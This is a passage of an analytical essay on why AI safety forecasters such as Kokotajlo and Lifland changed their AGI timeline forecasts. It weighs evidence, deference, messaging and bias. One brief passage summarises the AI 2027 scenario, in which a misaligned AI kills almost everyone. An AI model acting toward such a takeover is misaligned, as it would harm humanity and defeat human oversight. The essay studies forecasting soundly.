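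These results make the shift towards earlier dates easier to justify. Forecasters who keep predicting slower progress than occurs have learned that their picture of AI was wrong, and they should also move their forecasts for later milestones earlier unless they have a reason to expect a slowdown. The results also count against treating the median expert's forecast as neutral and any earlier date as a sign of bias.

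But they don't show that the people with the earliest dates had good reasons for them. Suppose that in early 2025 two people each gave a 50% chance to an advance that then happened. One had studied the trend in METR's results. The other had mistaken her decision weight for her credence, which was only 20%. Both get the same score on that question. The first person's method may work again, while the second will keep overestimating the chance of anything she considers urgent.

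Success on one striking question is also weak evidence of forecasting skill unless we count the questions people have forgotten. Suppose the mathematics result was one of twenty equally unlikely developments and the other nineteen didn't happen. A forecaster who gave each a 2.3% chance would have an average squared error of 0.05. One who gave each a 50% chance would have an error of 0.25, five times as large, despite being closer on the Olympiad question.

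Forecasts about AI are difficult to score because someone has to decide when AI first reached each milestone. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which graded AI researchers' old predictions for such milestones, calls that judgement hard and subjective.

The outcomes also aren't independent. Faster progress in 2025 and 2026 raised scores in mathematics, programming and research together, so anyone who leaned towards early dates, for good reasons or bad, would have done well on all of them. Eighteen months of fast progress is therefore closer to one test than to twenty, and it tests only near-term forecasts. An expert who badly underestimated the next year's benchmarks may still be right about 2050 if those benchmarks don't measure the remaining obstacles to AGI.

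## Why individual forecasters changed their dates

A few forecasters have published reasons along with their dates, whereas survey medians don't show why anyone changed their mind. Kokotajlo and Lifland have the fullest record. In January 2026, AI Futures Project listed the median AGI dates each had given over the years. They now define AGI as AI that matches the top experts (TED-AI), but some older forecasts were for other milestones.

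| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2021 | 2030 (November 2020) | 2060 (2021) |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| Turn of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
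| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The last row subtracts from the January dates the year and a half by which, according to AI Futures Project, both medians moved earlier.

### Earlier dates before 2025

Kokotajlo's largest revision is also the worst documented. In early 2020 he gave human-level AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2040, which suggests a median of around 2050. In November 2020, the month he asked forum readers about leverage, he gave a 50% chance that the "point of no return" would come by 2030. The second median is twenty years earlier, but a point of no return could come well before human-level AI, so some of the difference comes from the change of milestone. The record contains no reason for the rest. If the leverage argument ever raised his credence in short timelines, it most likely did so then, but there is too little evidence to tell whether it did.

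His median dropped to 2027 in late 2022 and stayed there for two years. Keeping the same date as time passed was still a substantial revision. If we assume a constant yearly chance of arrival from each forecast onward, his median implied about 14% a year in December 2022 and 24% in January 2025.

Lifland started with a much later date and explained his reasoning more fully. In 2021 his median for transformative AI was 2060, and he discounted the views of people in AI safety because he thought the field was biased towards short timelines or attracted people who already had them. He moved his median to 2050 in July 2022 after badly underestimating progress on two tests of mathematics and general knowledge. By January 2024 it was 2038. He no longer remembers exactly why, but suggests that GPT-4 and a revised forecast by Ajeya Cotra influenced him.

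He attributes his next revision, from 2038 to 2035, at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines. This is the clearest case in either record of other people's views changing a forecast. The change may have been reasonable, since those people may have known things he didn't. But if any of them had confused a decision weight with a credence, he could have picked up the error without ever using the leverage argument himself. He moved to 2032 in December 2024 because early versions of the group's own model gave earlier dates than he expected, and because AI systems scored higher than he would have guessed on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks.

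### How AI 2027 got its year

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen worked full-time on *AI 2027*, with part-time help from Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. In the story, AI systems come close to automating all coding in early 2027, China steals the leading American company's model, and AI then improves itself to superintelligence within about a year. The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing and misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and finds a safer way to build its systems.

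Lifland explained the choice of year in *50*, an episode of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP (2026). He wrote the first draft in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median was 2027. Kokotajlo moved to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, but moving the story's events by even a year would have taken a lot of work. Lifland's own median at publication was 2031. The scenario was therefore set earlier than both men's medians, although 2027 was close to the year each thought most likely.

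On the website, the authors called the scenario their "best guess". In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander called it an "80th percentile fast scenario", which would mean roughly a one-in-five chance of things going at least that fast. Both descriptions are defensible, because the most likely single path can still be faster than most of the alternatives, but readers can learn only from Alexander's that the authors expected a later date.

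Detailed scenarios also tend to run fast because their writers leave out delays that they can't foresee individually. One forum reader compared this to planning a project. The listed steps might take four months, but a sensible estimate is six, because something usually goes wrong. Leaving out unlikely events can also make a story too uneventful. Lifland gave Filan the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance each month. A writer who always picks the likelier outcome will never include it, though it has about a 52% chance of happening at least once in two years.

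In 2026, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum called it a little disingenuous to choose 2027 for the scenario when the authors' medians were 2028 and 2031. A co-author replied that the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, since giving one person the final say seemed better than design by committee, and that the others thought 2027 plausible enough to help. The co-author conceded that pushing for a year between their medians would probably have been reasonable. The co-author also recalled giving some weight to another person's point that it was important to warn people that things could get crazy very soon, but wasn't sure this had made a difference. How well the story would spread had not been an explicit consideration, the co-author said.

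This is the closest anyone involved comes to saying that an early date deserved more attention than its probability alone justified, but it was about which year to publish. Lifland's median was four years later than the scenario's, so he could help publicize an early date without adopting it as his forecast.

Kokotajlo's position was different because he had expected AI in 2027 for most of the time he worked on the project. On LessWrong, a reader asked whether the authors believed in the date or wanted one close enough to frighten people. Kokotajlo answered that he "honestly thought the timeline was that short", and that his median was now the end of 2028. His earlier statements support this, except that his median had already moved a year later by publication day.

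### Whether the model produced the beliefs

The authors published quantitative forecasts alongside the story, and critics soon asked whether these had produced the 2027 date or only justified it. One version of the timelines model extrapolated METR's time horizons until AI could do all of an AI company's coding. It gave 45% weight to steady exponential growth, 45% to growth in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, and 10% to slower growth. Lifland expects doublings to speed up because AI should eventually beat humans at tasks of every length, which would make its time horizon infinite.

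A small change in how quickly the doubling times shrink, which is uncertain, can move the forecast by years. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months. If each takes 95% as long, they need 80 months. If the doubling time stays constant, the horizon never becomes infinite.

One critic concluded that the authors had tuned such numbers to fit their intuitions, and said they might as well have drawn the graph by hand. He still gave those intuitions some weight because the authors had good forecasting records. A defender replied that the model was a sanity check on whether a wider view of AI contradicted existing trends, and that no simple extrapolation could produce such a view. The critic answered that a model with so many adjustable numbers could be made to agree with almost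 any view, so it would be a weak check.

Lifland accepted some of this. He had tried not to tune the model to his beliefs, but thought he had probably done so to some extent unintentionally. The authors also apologized for publicizing a graph that didn't represent the model's typical results. When forecasters from the company FutureSearch chose their own inputs, the model's median was 2032, compared with 2027 or 2028 using the authors' inputs. The difference of four or five years came from judgement about the inputs, though it doesn't show whose judgement was better.

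Kokotajlo had settled on 2027 by the end of 2022, well before the group built its model, which is strong evidence that the date did not come from the model. Lifland told Filan that Kokotajlo's intuition in early 2024 was that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that companies had done little training aimed at those. Lifland also said that the timelines forecast mainly explained the authors' reasoning, and that they did not work out the date in the model and then write the story around it.

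But the modelling then changed Kokotajlo's and Lifland's beliefs, bringing their dates closer together. Kokotajlo said his main reason for moving to 2028 was an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic that became part of the published forecast. He added that he probably found it convincing because events such as a slowdown in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, had already shaped his intuitions. The modelling moved Lifland's date earlier, from 2035 towards 2031.

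Bias can still affect judgements about uncertain inputs. To guard against this, Lifland wrote down how much harder he thought very long tasks were than shorter ones before checking what his answers implied for the speed-up in doublings. He then chose a value for the speed-up that roughly matched his answers, giving a little weight to past data. This makes deliberate tuning less likely, but his estimates of difficulty could themselves be biased.

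### Later dates in 2025

Between January 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved about three and a half years later. If his estimate of the yearly chance had stayed constant, the median would have moved only one year. The yearly chance implied by his median fell from 24% to 13%, slightly below its level in December 2022.

His reasons changed during the year. After accepting the argument that persuaded him in February, he moved his date to the end of 2029 following a conversation with Greenblatt. In November he said that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland moved from 2031 to 2033 in July because of corrections to the model and evidence of "downlift", meaning that AI tools might slow programmers down. He moved to 2035 in November after seeing early results from a new model.

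Most of this change came from reinterpreting evidence rather than from new measurements. The model that AI Futures Project published in December 2025 put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point. They said improvements to the model had changed their views more than new data had. Kokotajlo still felt that full coding automation could not be more than five years away, but he thought his intuitions were probably wrong, so he mostly followed the model.

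The leverage hypothesis predicts that someone who has planned around early arrival will resist later dates. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI and founded an organization to warn people about what might happen within a few years, yet he accepted a much later date because of a calculation that contradicted his intuition. This counts against the hypothesis, though less than it would if he had disliked the conclusion. He told LessWrong readers that lengthening timelines had been "really nice, psychologically" after the years from 2020 to 2024. Relief could have made him quicker to accept a later date and hidden any reluctance that came from his plans.

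Lifland's record also counts against the hypothesis. In April 2025 the group's models predicted a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028, but he kept his own median at 2030 because he suspected the models had flaws. Someone inclined to favour early dates could have accepted the models' output.

### Earlier dates in 2026

In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project gave several reasons, which differ in how directly they depend on new data:

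- Three new models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, continued the fast growth in time horizons since 2024. METR had also revised its measurements, and the revised trend was faster.
- Partly because of these results and partly because they reanalysed older ones, the forecasters shortened their estimates of the doubling time. Both had used 5.5 months. Kokotajlo changed to 4 and Lifland to 4.5.
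- Kokotajlo had thought that an Automated Coder would need to complete tasks of three years' length with 80% reliability. He cut this to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The third change involved the most judgement, since no measurement shows what time horizon is enough to replace a company's programmers. But a simple calculation suggests it wasn't the main cause of the shift. In April the best models could do tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. Counting a year as 2,000 working hours, they needed 12 more doublings to reach a three-year horizon, or 10.4 to reach a one-year horizon. At 5.5 months per doubling, the three-year horizon was 66 months away. At 4 months per doubling, the one-year horizon was 42 months away. The lower requirement accounts for six to nine of the 24 months saved, depending on whether one changes the requirement or the doubling time first. In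 the actual model, later doublings can go faster, which should make the requirement matter even less.

Lifland's date moved at least as far as Kokotajlo's, although the update doesn't mention a similar cut in Lifland's requirement. So the evidence they had in common was enough to produce a shift that large without the assumption that depended most on Kokotajlo's impressions.

They also gave some weight to the views of several AI company researchers they respected, who still expected automated research even sooner than the forecasters did. They reasoned that if nobody at the companies had expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be good evidence against it, so the fact that some people did must be at least weak evidence for it. This reasoning is sound if they also count the many researchers with later dates, as they said they did. But company researchers may have financial reasons for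 optimism, and repeating the same prediction adds little evidence.

Another forecaster, commenting on AI Futures Project's April update, changed his stated view without any new evidence. He first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland. After looking at his own numbers more carefully, he decided he was quite close to Lifland and moved to slightly later dates, remarking that his views weren't very stable. Small revisions by any one person may therefore mean little.

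*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published that August, added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The uplift method assumes that the gain above normal speed grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated current uplift at 2 (a gain of 1) and thought an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20 (a gain of 19). That increase takes about 4.2 doublings. He estimated five months per doubling, or 21 months in total, which gives a date in the spring of 2028.

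Surveys of Anthropic employees implied a shorter doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would have given a date around November 2027. Kokotajlo chose five months partly because Lifland and Greenblatt, whose opinions he respected, thought growth was slower. Deference therefore made his estimate about six months later, so deference within the safety community does not always shorten timelines.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate teams, because the same people chose the inputs for each method. They said they had tried to choose the inputs before looking at the results, but might have been biased towards confirming their existing views. Lifland had also seen the results of a simplified uplift model before choosing his uplift inputs.

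According to a reader of AI Futures Project's August post, Kokotajlo's new median for TED-AI was November 2028, about seven months earlier than in April. The reader also reported that his most likely year had moved from 2027 to 2028, and that his chance of arrival by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23%. He had therefore become more confident that TED-AI would arrive in the next few years, but not that it would arrive by the end of 2027. The chance of arrival by a fixed date should also fall slightly as time passes without an arrival.

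Another reader asked whether OpenAI's Astra model had affected the forecast. One of the forecasters answered in a comment on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it had not, because the group already expected a more powerful model every few months. Carlsmith recommends this discipline, and it is some evidence against bias.

The group's forecasts changed more sharply in November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic. The new range for TED-AI before 2028 was 35–65%, and even its low end was about one and a half times the 23% reported for Kokotajlo in August. This large shift came within weeks of a large surprise, so it fits the ordinary explanation better than a gradual influence from career plans.

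Metaculus forecasters changed their dates less over the year than Kokotajlo, whose median became about two years earlier between January and August. The Metaculus median for general AI was October 2032 in July and, according to a reader of the August post, February 2033 in early September. The leverage hypothesis predicts this kind of gap, but a gap would also be expected because Kokotajlo and Lifland based their forecasts mainly on progress in coding, while the Metaculus question also requires AI to assemble a model car.

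### Cotra and Erdil

Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI comparable to the human brain, and when someone could afford it. Its median date for transformative AI was 2050. In August 2022 she moved her own median to around 2040. Her reasons included surprisingly fast progress in some areas and a greater expectation that training on short tasks would be enough. She also lowered her bar for transformative AI, putting more emphasis on systems that could automate AI research. Part of the ten-year shift therefore came from the change of definition, and only part of the rest came from new results. None of these reasons concerns the value of working on early scenarios.

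Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research institute Epoch AI, was one of the best-known forecasters with long timelines. In 2023 he, Cotra and Kokotajlo each estimated when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's median was four years away and Erdil's was about forty. Ord reports that Erdil's more recent median for the full automation of remote work is 2045, nearly two decades earlier than before, and that Kokotajlo's distribution has moved later since 2023.

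The simplest explanation is that AI progressed more slowly than Kokotajlo expected and faster than Erdil expected, so both moved towards what happened. A general drift towards short timelines would not have moved Kokotajlo's dates later. But people who read and respect each other can also converge through deference, and their convergence doesn't show that the truth lies between them. Most of the convergence has come from Erdil. Ord wrote in March 2026, before Kokotajlo's dates moved earlier again. By August, Kokotajlo's median was little more than a year later than in 2023. Under a constant yearly chance, the passage of time alone would have moved it almost three years later.

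Benchmark results alone may not lead the two sides to agree. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* contrasts Lifland with Mechanize, a company Erdil helped found. They disagree about how closely benchmark scores track progress towards human-level AI, so they could predict the same scores and still expect human-level AI at very different dates.

Kokotajlo and Lifland haven't converged since early 2025 either, although they work together and use the same model. Their medians were eleven years apart in January 2024, three in April 2025, and about four in April 2026. When a reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* pointed out that they weren't getting closer, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. Since they share so much evidence, most of the remaining gap probably comes from how they interpret it.

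### A bias that revisions would not reveal

Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates later for most of 2025 and earlier in 2026, and their explanations usually fit the direction of the change. These records count against the idea that forecasters in the safety community only move their dates earlier. But they don't rule out a constant bias, because a forecaster with one would also revise in both directions.

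Kokotajlo's reasons for changing his dates can't show whether those dates were consistently too early, because they explain why he moved from one date to the next, not why he started where he did. Suppose the evidence supported a median of 2030 in April 2025, the end of 2032 in January 2026 and late 2030 in August 2026. Someone who responded correctly to every development but always gave a date two years too early would have said 2028, the end of 2030 and late 2028, which is almost exactly what Kokotajlo said. Someone with no bias would have given his dates too if the evidence supported them. To tell which is right, we would need to know much more about how he reached 2030 in the autumn of 2020.

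## What participants say shaped their beliefs

Kokotajlo and Lifland have kept unusually full records of their reasons, but other people have also said publicly what influenced them, mostly in LessWrong discussions. Some describe what shaped their own beliefs, while others explain why somebody else thinks AI is near. The first kind of account deserves more trust, but even honest people who remember whom they talked to may be wrong about what persuaded them.

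### Deference

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Do confident short timelines make sense?* is a written debate with Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher. In it, Demski says that for several years his timelines have depended heavily on whom he talked to last. His median date for superintelligence is decades away after he talks with Benson-Tilsen or Sam Eisenstat, and less than ten years away after he talks with Kokotajlo or Samuel Buteau.

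If each conversation had taught him something lasting, his median should have settled. Suppose one camp's view implies a median of 5 years and the other's a median of 30, both with a constant yearly chance of arrival. Someone who gave the two views equal credence would have a median of about 11 years. She would keep that median after lunch with either camp unless she heard something new, because she would already have taken into account what both sides usually say.

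Deference of this kind moves people towards the dates held by those around them, whether early or late, so its effect on the field depends on who talks to whom. A newcomer who works among people like Kokotajlo will end up with much earlier dates than an equally deferential newcomer who works among people like Benson-Tilsen.

Demski adds that his timelines have become shorter on average, and he explains why he has recently favored early dates. The release of o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, convinced him that the leading companies could change their methods when the old ones stopped producing gains. *AI 2027* then persuaded him that language models need only keep improving at the skills that speed up AI research, and that their other skills can catch up later. He had also seen the models' need for vast amounts of text as a sign of longer timelines, until he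 read about a competition in which small models reached roughly GPT-2's level after training on about as much language as a person learns from.

These are reasons about AI, but one of them comes from a scenario that Kokotajlo led, and Demski's timelines get shorter when he talks with certain people, including Kokotajlo. A good argument from a friend is both evidence and social influence, and Demski may not know how much each contributed. He agreed to the debate partly to find out whether he could defend his views or whether they would change again depending on who he was talking to.

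Early in the debate, Demski argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped at about the human level. He pointed out that GPT-1 wrote roughly like an elementary-school pupil in 2018 and that Claude 3 Opus performed roughly like a graduate student in 2024. Benson-Tilsen replied that models learn mostly from what humans have written, so their progress could well stall within the human range. Demski accepted that this defeated his argument as he wrote it, but he kept his conclusion and defended it on other grounds. He may have had several reasons for his conclusion, or the argument he gave up may never have been what convinced him.

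Benson-Tilsen thinks that people often repeat arguments for short timelines because they already believe timelines are short. In another LessWrong discussion, he said that many people with short timelines can repeat sentences that came from somebody's legitimate reasoning, but didn't get their dates by trying to work out when AGI would come.

A reader disputed this, citing himself as an example. He said most of his views on timelines came from other people's ideas, but he had thought about those ideas and judged whether they seemed true. He considered it normal and appropriate to adopt someone else's good argument. Benson-Tilsen was sceptical that this reader, or most people like him, had done enough checking to remove the dangers of deference. He said he could recognize people who hadn't, because they can't hold an interesting conversation about the subject. He said they lack examples that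 stand up to questioning, or any sense of what remains unresolved.

That test is hard to apply fairly, since people tend to find their opponents' examples weak. Another reader replied that most people in a fast-growing field specialize, so many won't be able to explain their timelines, whether or not short timelines are correct. If so, Benson-Tilsen's observation is evidence of how the belief spread, but very weak evidence about whether it is true.

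Another participant pointed out that people rely on general impressions for most beliefs they can't easily check, and that this often works well. Benson-Tilsen answered that timelines are a bad subject for this approach because the question is unusually uncertain, hype and deference strongly affect what people believe about it, and a great many decisions depend on the answer. He compared it to the origin of COVID, on which whole communities are confident of opposite answers.

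The decisions he had in mind included funding. He said he had talked to more than five funders concerned with existential risk about enhancing human intelligence, and that every one of them had dismissed it because timelines are short. This is a second-hand report from someone who wants the funding, and he doesn't name the funders. It is unclear whether they expected AI soon or only thought it more important to prepare for its early arrival. Short timelines make such research less attractive but don't settle whether to fund it. Even a funder who gave AI a 60% chance of arriving before the research paid off would only need it to be 2.5 times as good as a quick project, other things being equal.

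In a comment on Ord's essay for Forethought, Greenblatt said he usually gives probabilities somewhat closer to the view he would hold without deferring to anyone, to avoid "deference cascades". Suppose that, thinking independently, Ann gives early arrival a 60% chance and Bob gives it 20%, and that each will move halfway towards the other's stated number. If Bob hears Ann's number first and then announces 40%, Ann will move only to 50%, because his number already reflects her opinion. If he announces his original 20%, she will move to 40%, which gives their two views equal weight.

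Because of this practice, a reader who takes his 50% chance of full automation within five years as his final view, with deference to others included, will overestimate his confidence. He thinks the difference is small.

Other people openly recommend deferring to AI developers. One LessWrong reader argued that surveys of academics count for much less than what the people building the technology say. He said that if only one group is making a product and it tells you something about that product, you should believe it unless you have a very strong argument to the contrary. The developers have evidence that outsiders lack, as the redactions in METR's report on Anthropic show. They also have a lot of money at stake, which is a reason to discount what they say, but not to ignore it.

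### Attention to early forecasts

Even people who weigh forecasts carefully will go wrong if the forecasts they hear are unrepresentative. In 2025 Valentine, who joined the community around LessWrong in 2011, published *Consider chilling out in 2028*, which proposed that the community stop and reconsider its focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 felt much as it did in 2025. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that 2028 was the wrong year. He said most people he knew with reasonably short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so they would learn little from reaching 2028 safely.

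If one person gave AI a 20% chance of arriving before 2028 and another gave it 5%, and it didn't arrive by then, that would favour the second forecast by only about 1.2 to 1 (95% against 80%).

Valentine replied that he hadn't known this, because almost everything he heard was from people worried about the next few years. He later said that Habryka had shown him that some of his assumptions were wrong. Valentine had made the mistake that Cotton-Barratt warned about ten years earlier, even though he had been around the community for fourteen years. But his mistake was about what other people believed, and he didn't say that it had changed his own estimate of when AI would arrive.

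Another commenter thought the mistake was easy to make. *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay series that also predicted rapid progress, each had their own website and reached ordinary readers, while more cautious forecasts mostly stayed on the forums. An outsider who didn't look closely would reasonably conclude that AI safety researchers' median forecasts fell between 2027 and 2029.

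Habryka agreed that coverage was biased towards very short timelines and defended the bias. He argued that a reasonable government would have to act now if AI were coming very soon, but could deal with a later arrival when the time came. He used this urgency premise to explain what people pay attention to, without claiming that early arrival was likely. But he also expected many people to come away thinking that the field had confidently predicted short timelines, and expected that impression to cause social conflict in most scenarios where AI came later.

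He was only half persuaded by his own defence. He doubted that governments would respond sensibly, and thought it would be very hard to do anything about timelines of less than five years, but that people should still try. He was much more hopeful about timelines of five to fifteen years, and said he would be glad to help anyone who wanted to write something like *AI 2027* about a later date.

A commenter replying to Habryka said that the strategic case for giving early scenarios extra attention, whatever its merits, doesn't seem to be why short forecasts are more popular than long ones. In the commenter's view, people who want to direct their attention strategically should first correct for that popularity, then decide how much extra weight early scenarios deserve. Otherwise, the commenter said, their weighting is unlikely to be even roughly right.

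An invented example shows how the attention early forecasts get can differ from the attention they deserve. Suppose early arrival has a probability of one third, and a third of published forecasts name an early date, but readers share each of these six times as often as a later one. Early forecasts will then make up three-quarters of what people see. If an early scenario deserves twice as much attention as an equally likely later one, the right share is half. A reader who took three-quarters as a measure of expert opinion would be even further off, because the correct figure is one third.

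Habryka said he agreed and also wanted more coverage of later dates. By the end of the exchange, both thought early scenarios got too much attention, though neither had measured that attention.

Ord thinks that some speakers weight dates by importance while others report plain probability. He also sees many more pleas for work on very short timelines than on long ones. In his essay for Forethought, he adds that academics who name a year may hope listeners will take it as a median, but most people take it as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

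Some speakers choose an early date because they think the public needs to hear it. One commenter on Valentine's post suggested that *AI 2027* might have been meant to tell people that transformative AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, about a hundred times what most of them assumed, so they needed to think that scenario through. The commenter's own median was 2030 to 2032. The comment was a guess about someone else's motives, and Kokotajlo had already said in the same thread that he really did expect AI that soon, but it still clearly states a reason to publicize an early date that one thinks unlikely.

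Valentine doubted that the public would understand a message about a 10% chance of disaster. In his experience, most people act as if such a disaster either won't happen or certainly will, so the message would move many of them straight from ignoring the danger to expecting it.

A simplification that might be defensible in a newspaper can also turn up in conversations between colleagues who want an accurate estimate. In another LessWrong discussion, one reader took another to be arguing that the public can absorb only one idea, and that it should be that AGI is near, provided the probability isn't very low. The first reader objected that he had been asking how members of the community should talk to each other, and the second admitted missing that.

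### Money and distress

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published an essay that described short timelines as a scam. She argued that people who say AI is near attract more funding than people who say it is distant, so their predictions deserve suspicion. She attributed the early dates to incentives across the whole industry, without relying on the leverage argument.

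One reader agreed with Taylor that businesses were probably too optimistic, for roughly the reasons she gave, but rejected much of the rest of her argument. He said that most of the people he knew who were promoting short timelines worked for nonprofits, and that many of the people she criticized were AI professors. He also objected to the word "scam" because it suggested deliberate lying, while he thought much of the evidence pointed to honest people with unconscious biases. He said Taylor would probably be offended if he called her a liar and then explained that he only meant she was biased like everyone else.

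His reply about nonprofits is weaker than it looks, because nonprofits may also raise more money by warning that danger is imminent rather than distant. But he was right that bias in one direction doesn't make the opposite conclusion true. If an advertiser exaggerates how soon a product will be ready, a customer should ignore the advertisement and look for better evidence, which may still indicate that the product is coming soon.

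Other participants have suspected bias towards late dates. A reader discussing Open Philanthropy's estimate of around 2050 observed that reasonable changes to the model would have given earlier dates, so its builders could have adjusted it towards a respectable answer. He admitted that he couldn't show they had done so, and called the social-pressure hypothesis worryingly difficult to disprove. Another reader had long assumed that people's wish to live to see AGI made their forecasts too early, but had come to think that forecasts were biased towards late dates instead. Since there are plausible motives for erring in either direction, we can infer almost nothing about the size or direction of the error from the existence of a motive.

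Valentine's father used to say that people who can't face their own deaths imagine the end of the world instead. Valentine wasn't convinced that fear of death fully explained the community's alarm, and suggested that some members might carry distress from infancy, before they had words or even a sense of time. They would find the world itself frightening. Hearing others agree that everything is doomed would make them feel understood but wouldn't comfort them, so the group's alarm would keep growing.

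He compared the effect to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever without getting higher. He accepted that AI might be dangerous, and said he wasn't sure that anything like this was happening. He worried that people might choose what to say about a real problem for its emotional effect and lose track of whether it was accurate.

Several readers objected in the comments on *Consider chilling out in 2028*. One thought he was more traumatized and grimmer than most of the community, yet had much longer timelines. He blamed the group's poor reasoning partly on people deferring to others who were themselves deferring. His case shows that distress doesn't always produce short timelines, though a single exception can't disprove a tendency. Another reader said that even if forecasts were distorted, he could think of no reason to single out trauma as the cause. A third said the trauma explanation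 was too close to Bulverism, C. S. Lewis's name for explaining why opponents are mistaken without first showing that they are.

Some people in the thread had also changed their dates in ways that look more like responses to evidence than steadily growing alarm. Between about 2004 and 2007, one person who had thought seriously about superintelligence since the early 2000s estimated that it would arrive around 2035 to 2045. By about 2018 he had given up those dates, largely because nothing resembling ChatGPT existed. GPT-3 made him nervous again, and GPT-3.5 brought him back to his original forecast. Another person said he would work about as hard if his timelines were five years shorter or fifteen years longer, so he would have little to gain by believing in an early date.

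Valentine asked other readers what they should expect to see if his hypothesis were true, and suggested one test himself, which he thought would be slow and noisy. If distress made forecasts too pessimistic, AI should on average keep taking longer than the consensus expected. So far the results don't favour him, since most of the groups whose forecasts Todd checked had underestimated progress, at least in the near term.

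One reader proposed measuring people's feelings with a standard mood questionnaire or heart-rate data from their watches. Researchers could check whether people feel worse after becoming convinced that AI threatens humanity, and whether an exercise or meditation programme makes them less convinced. The second result would be more informative, because if treating people's distress changed their forecasts, Valentine's hypothesis would have some support. If people simply feel worse after hearing bad news, the belief probably caused the distress.

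Another reader thought fear made timelines hard to discuss. In this reader's account, someone who believes AI may kill them within two years will struggle to talk about the date calmly, so conversations with sceptics become tense and the sceptics stop trying. The reader didn't claim to know which dates were right. If the account is accurate, short timelines could become harder to correct, even when they were originally based on good evidence.

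People can also leave the field. A commenter on Valentine's post knew a student who had planned to work on alignment, took on far too much because everyone seemed to be working at full speed, and had a breakdown. If the people who take early dates most seriously are also the most likely to burn out, their departures would make the field's median timeline later and partly offset the recruitment of people who expect AI soon. It is hard to learn how often this happens from discussions among those who stayed.

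### Leverage reasoning and its rivals

None of the participants quoted here says that the leverage argument raised their own credence in early arrival. Those who mention the argument distinguish how likely early arrival is from how much weight it should get in decisions. Habryka used it to defend the attention that early scenarios get. In the discussion about repeated arguments, a reader said that the case for short timelines was weaker than its supporters usually assumed, and that early arrival didn't account for most of the probability but was likely enough to guide action. This evidence comes from a few public threads where nobody asked the question directly, and someone who had confused probability with decision weight might not know it.

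Benson-Tilsen, who expects later dates, comes closest to admitting that strategic concerns shaped his beliefs. He opened his debate with Demski by saying that people working on existential risk put too much effort into plans for AGI within ten years, and that he therefore wanted to argue that AGI wasn't extremely likely to come that soon. He doesn't say that this concern made him expect later dates, and his reasons for them are about AI. But anyone who argues about timelines for years because of such a concern, in either direction, runs the same risk as the debaters who gathered more arguments for the side they had to defend.

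| Explanation | What participants report | Why it is hard to weigh |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about AI | o1 and the small-model competition moved Demski. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 restored another commenter's old forecast | People may find supporting evidence after forming a view |
| Deference | Demski's median follows his last conversation. Lifland partly credits one revision to the people around him | It can move dates in either direction, and a colleague may have good evidence |
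| Selection into the field | Lifland suspected it in 2021, as did a reader of the safety leaders' survey | People who never joined, or who left, rarely take part in these discussions |
| Messaging | Habryka expects people to mistake coverage for confidence. Valentine had misjudged which dates were common | Nobody says that it changed their own forecast |
| Money or distress | Jessica Taylor and Valentine suspect them in other people | Nobody reports them as a cause of their own dates |
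| Leverage reasoning | Nobody reports that it raised their credence | People who made the mistake might not notice it |
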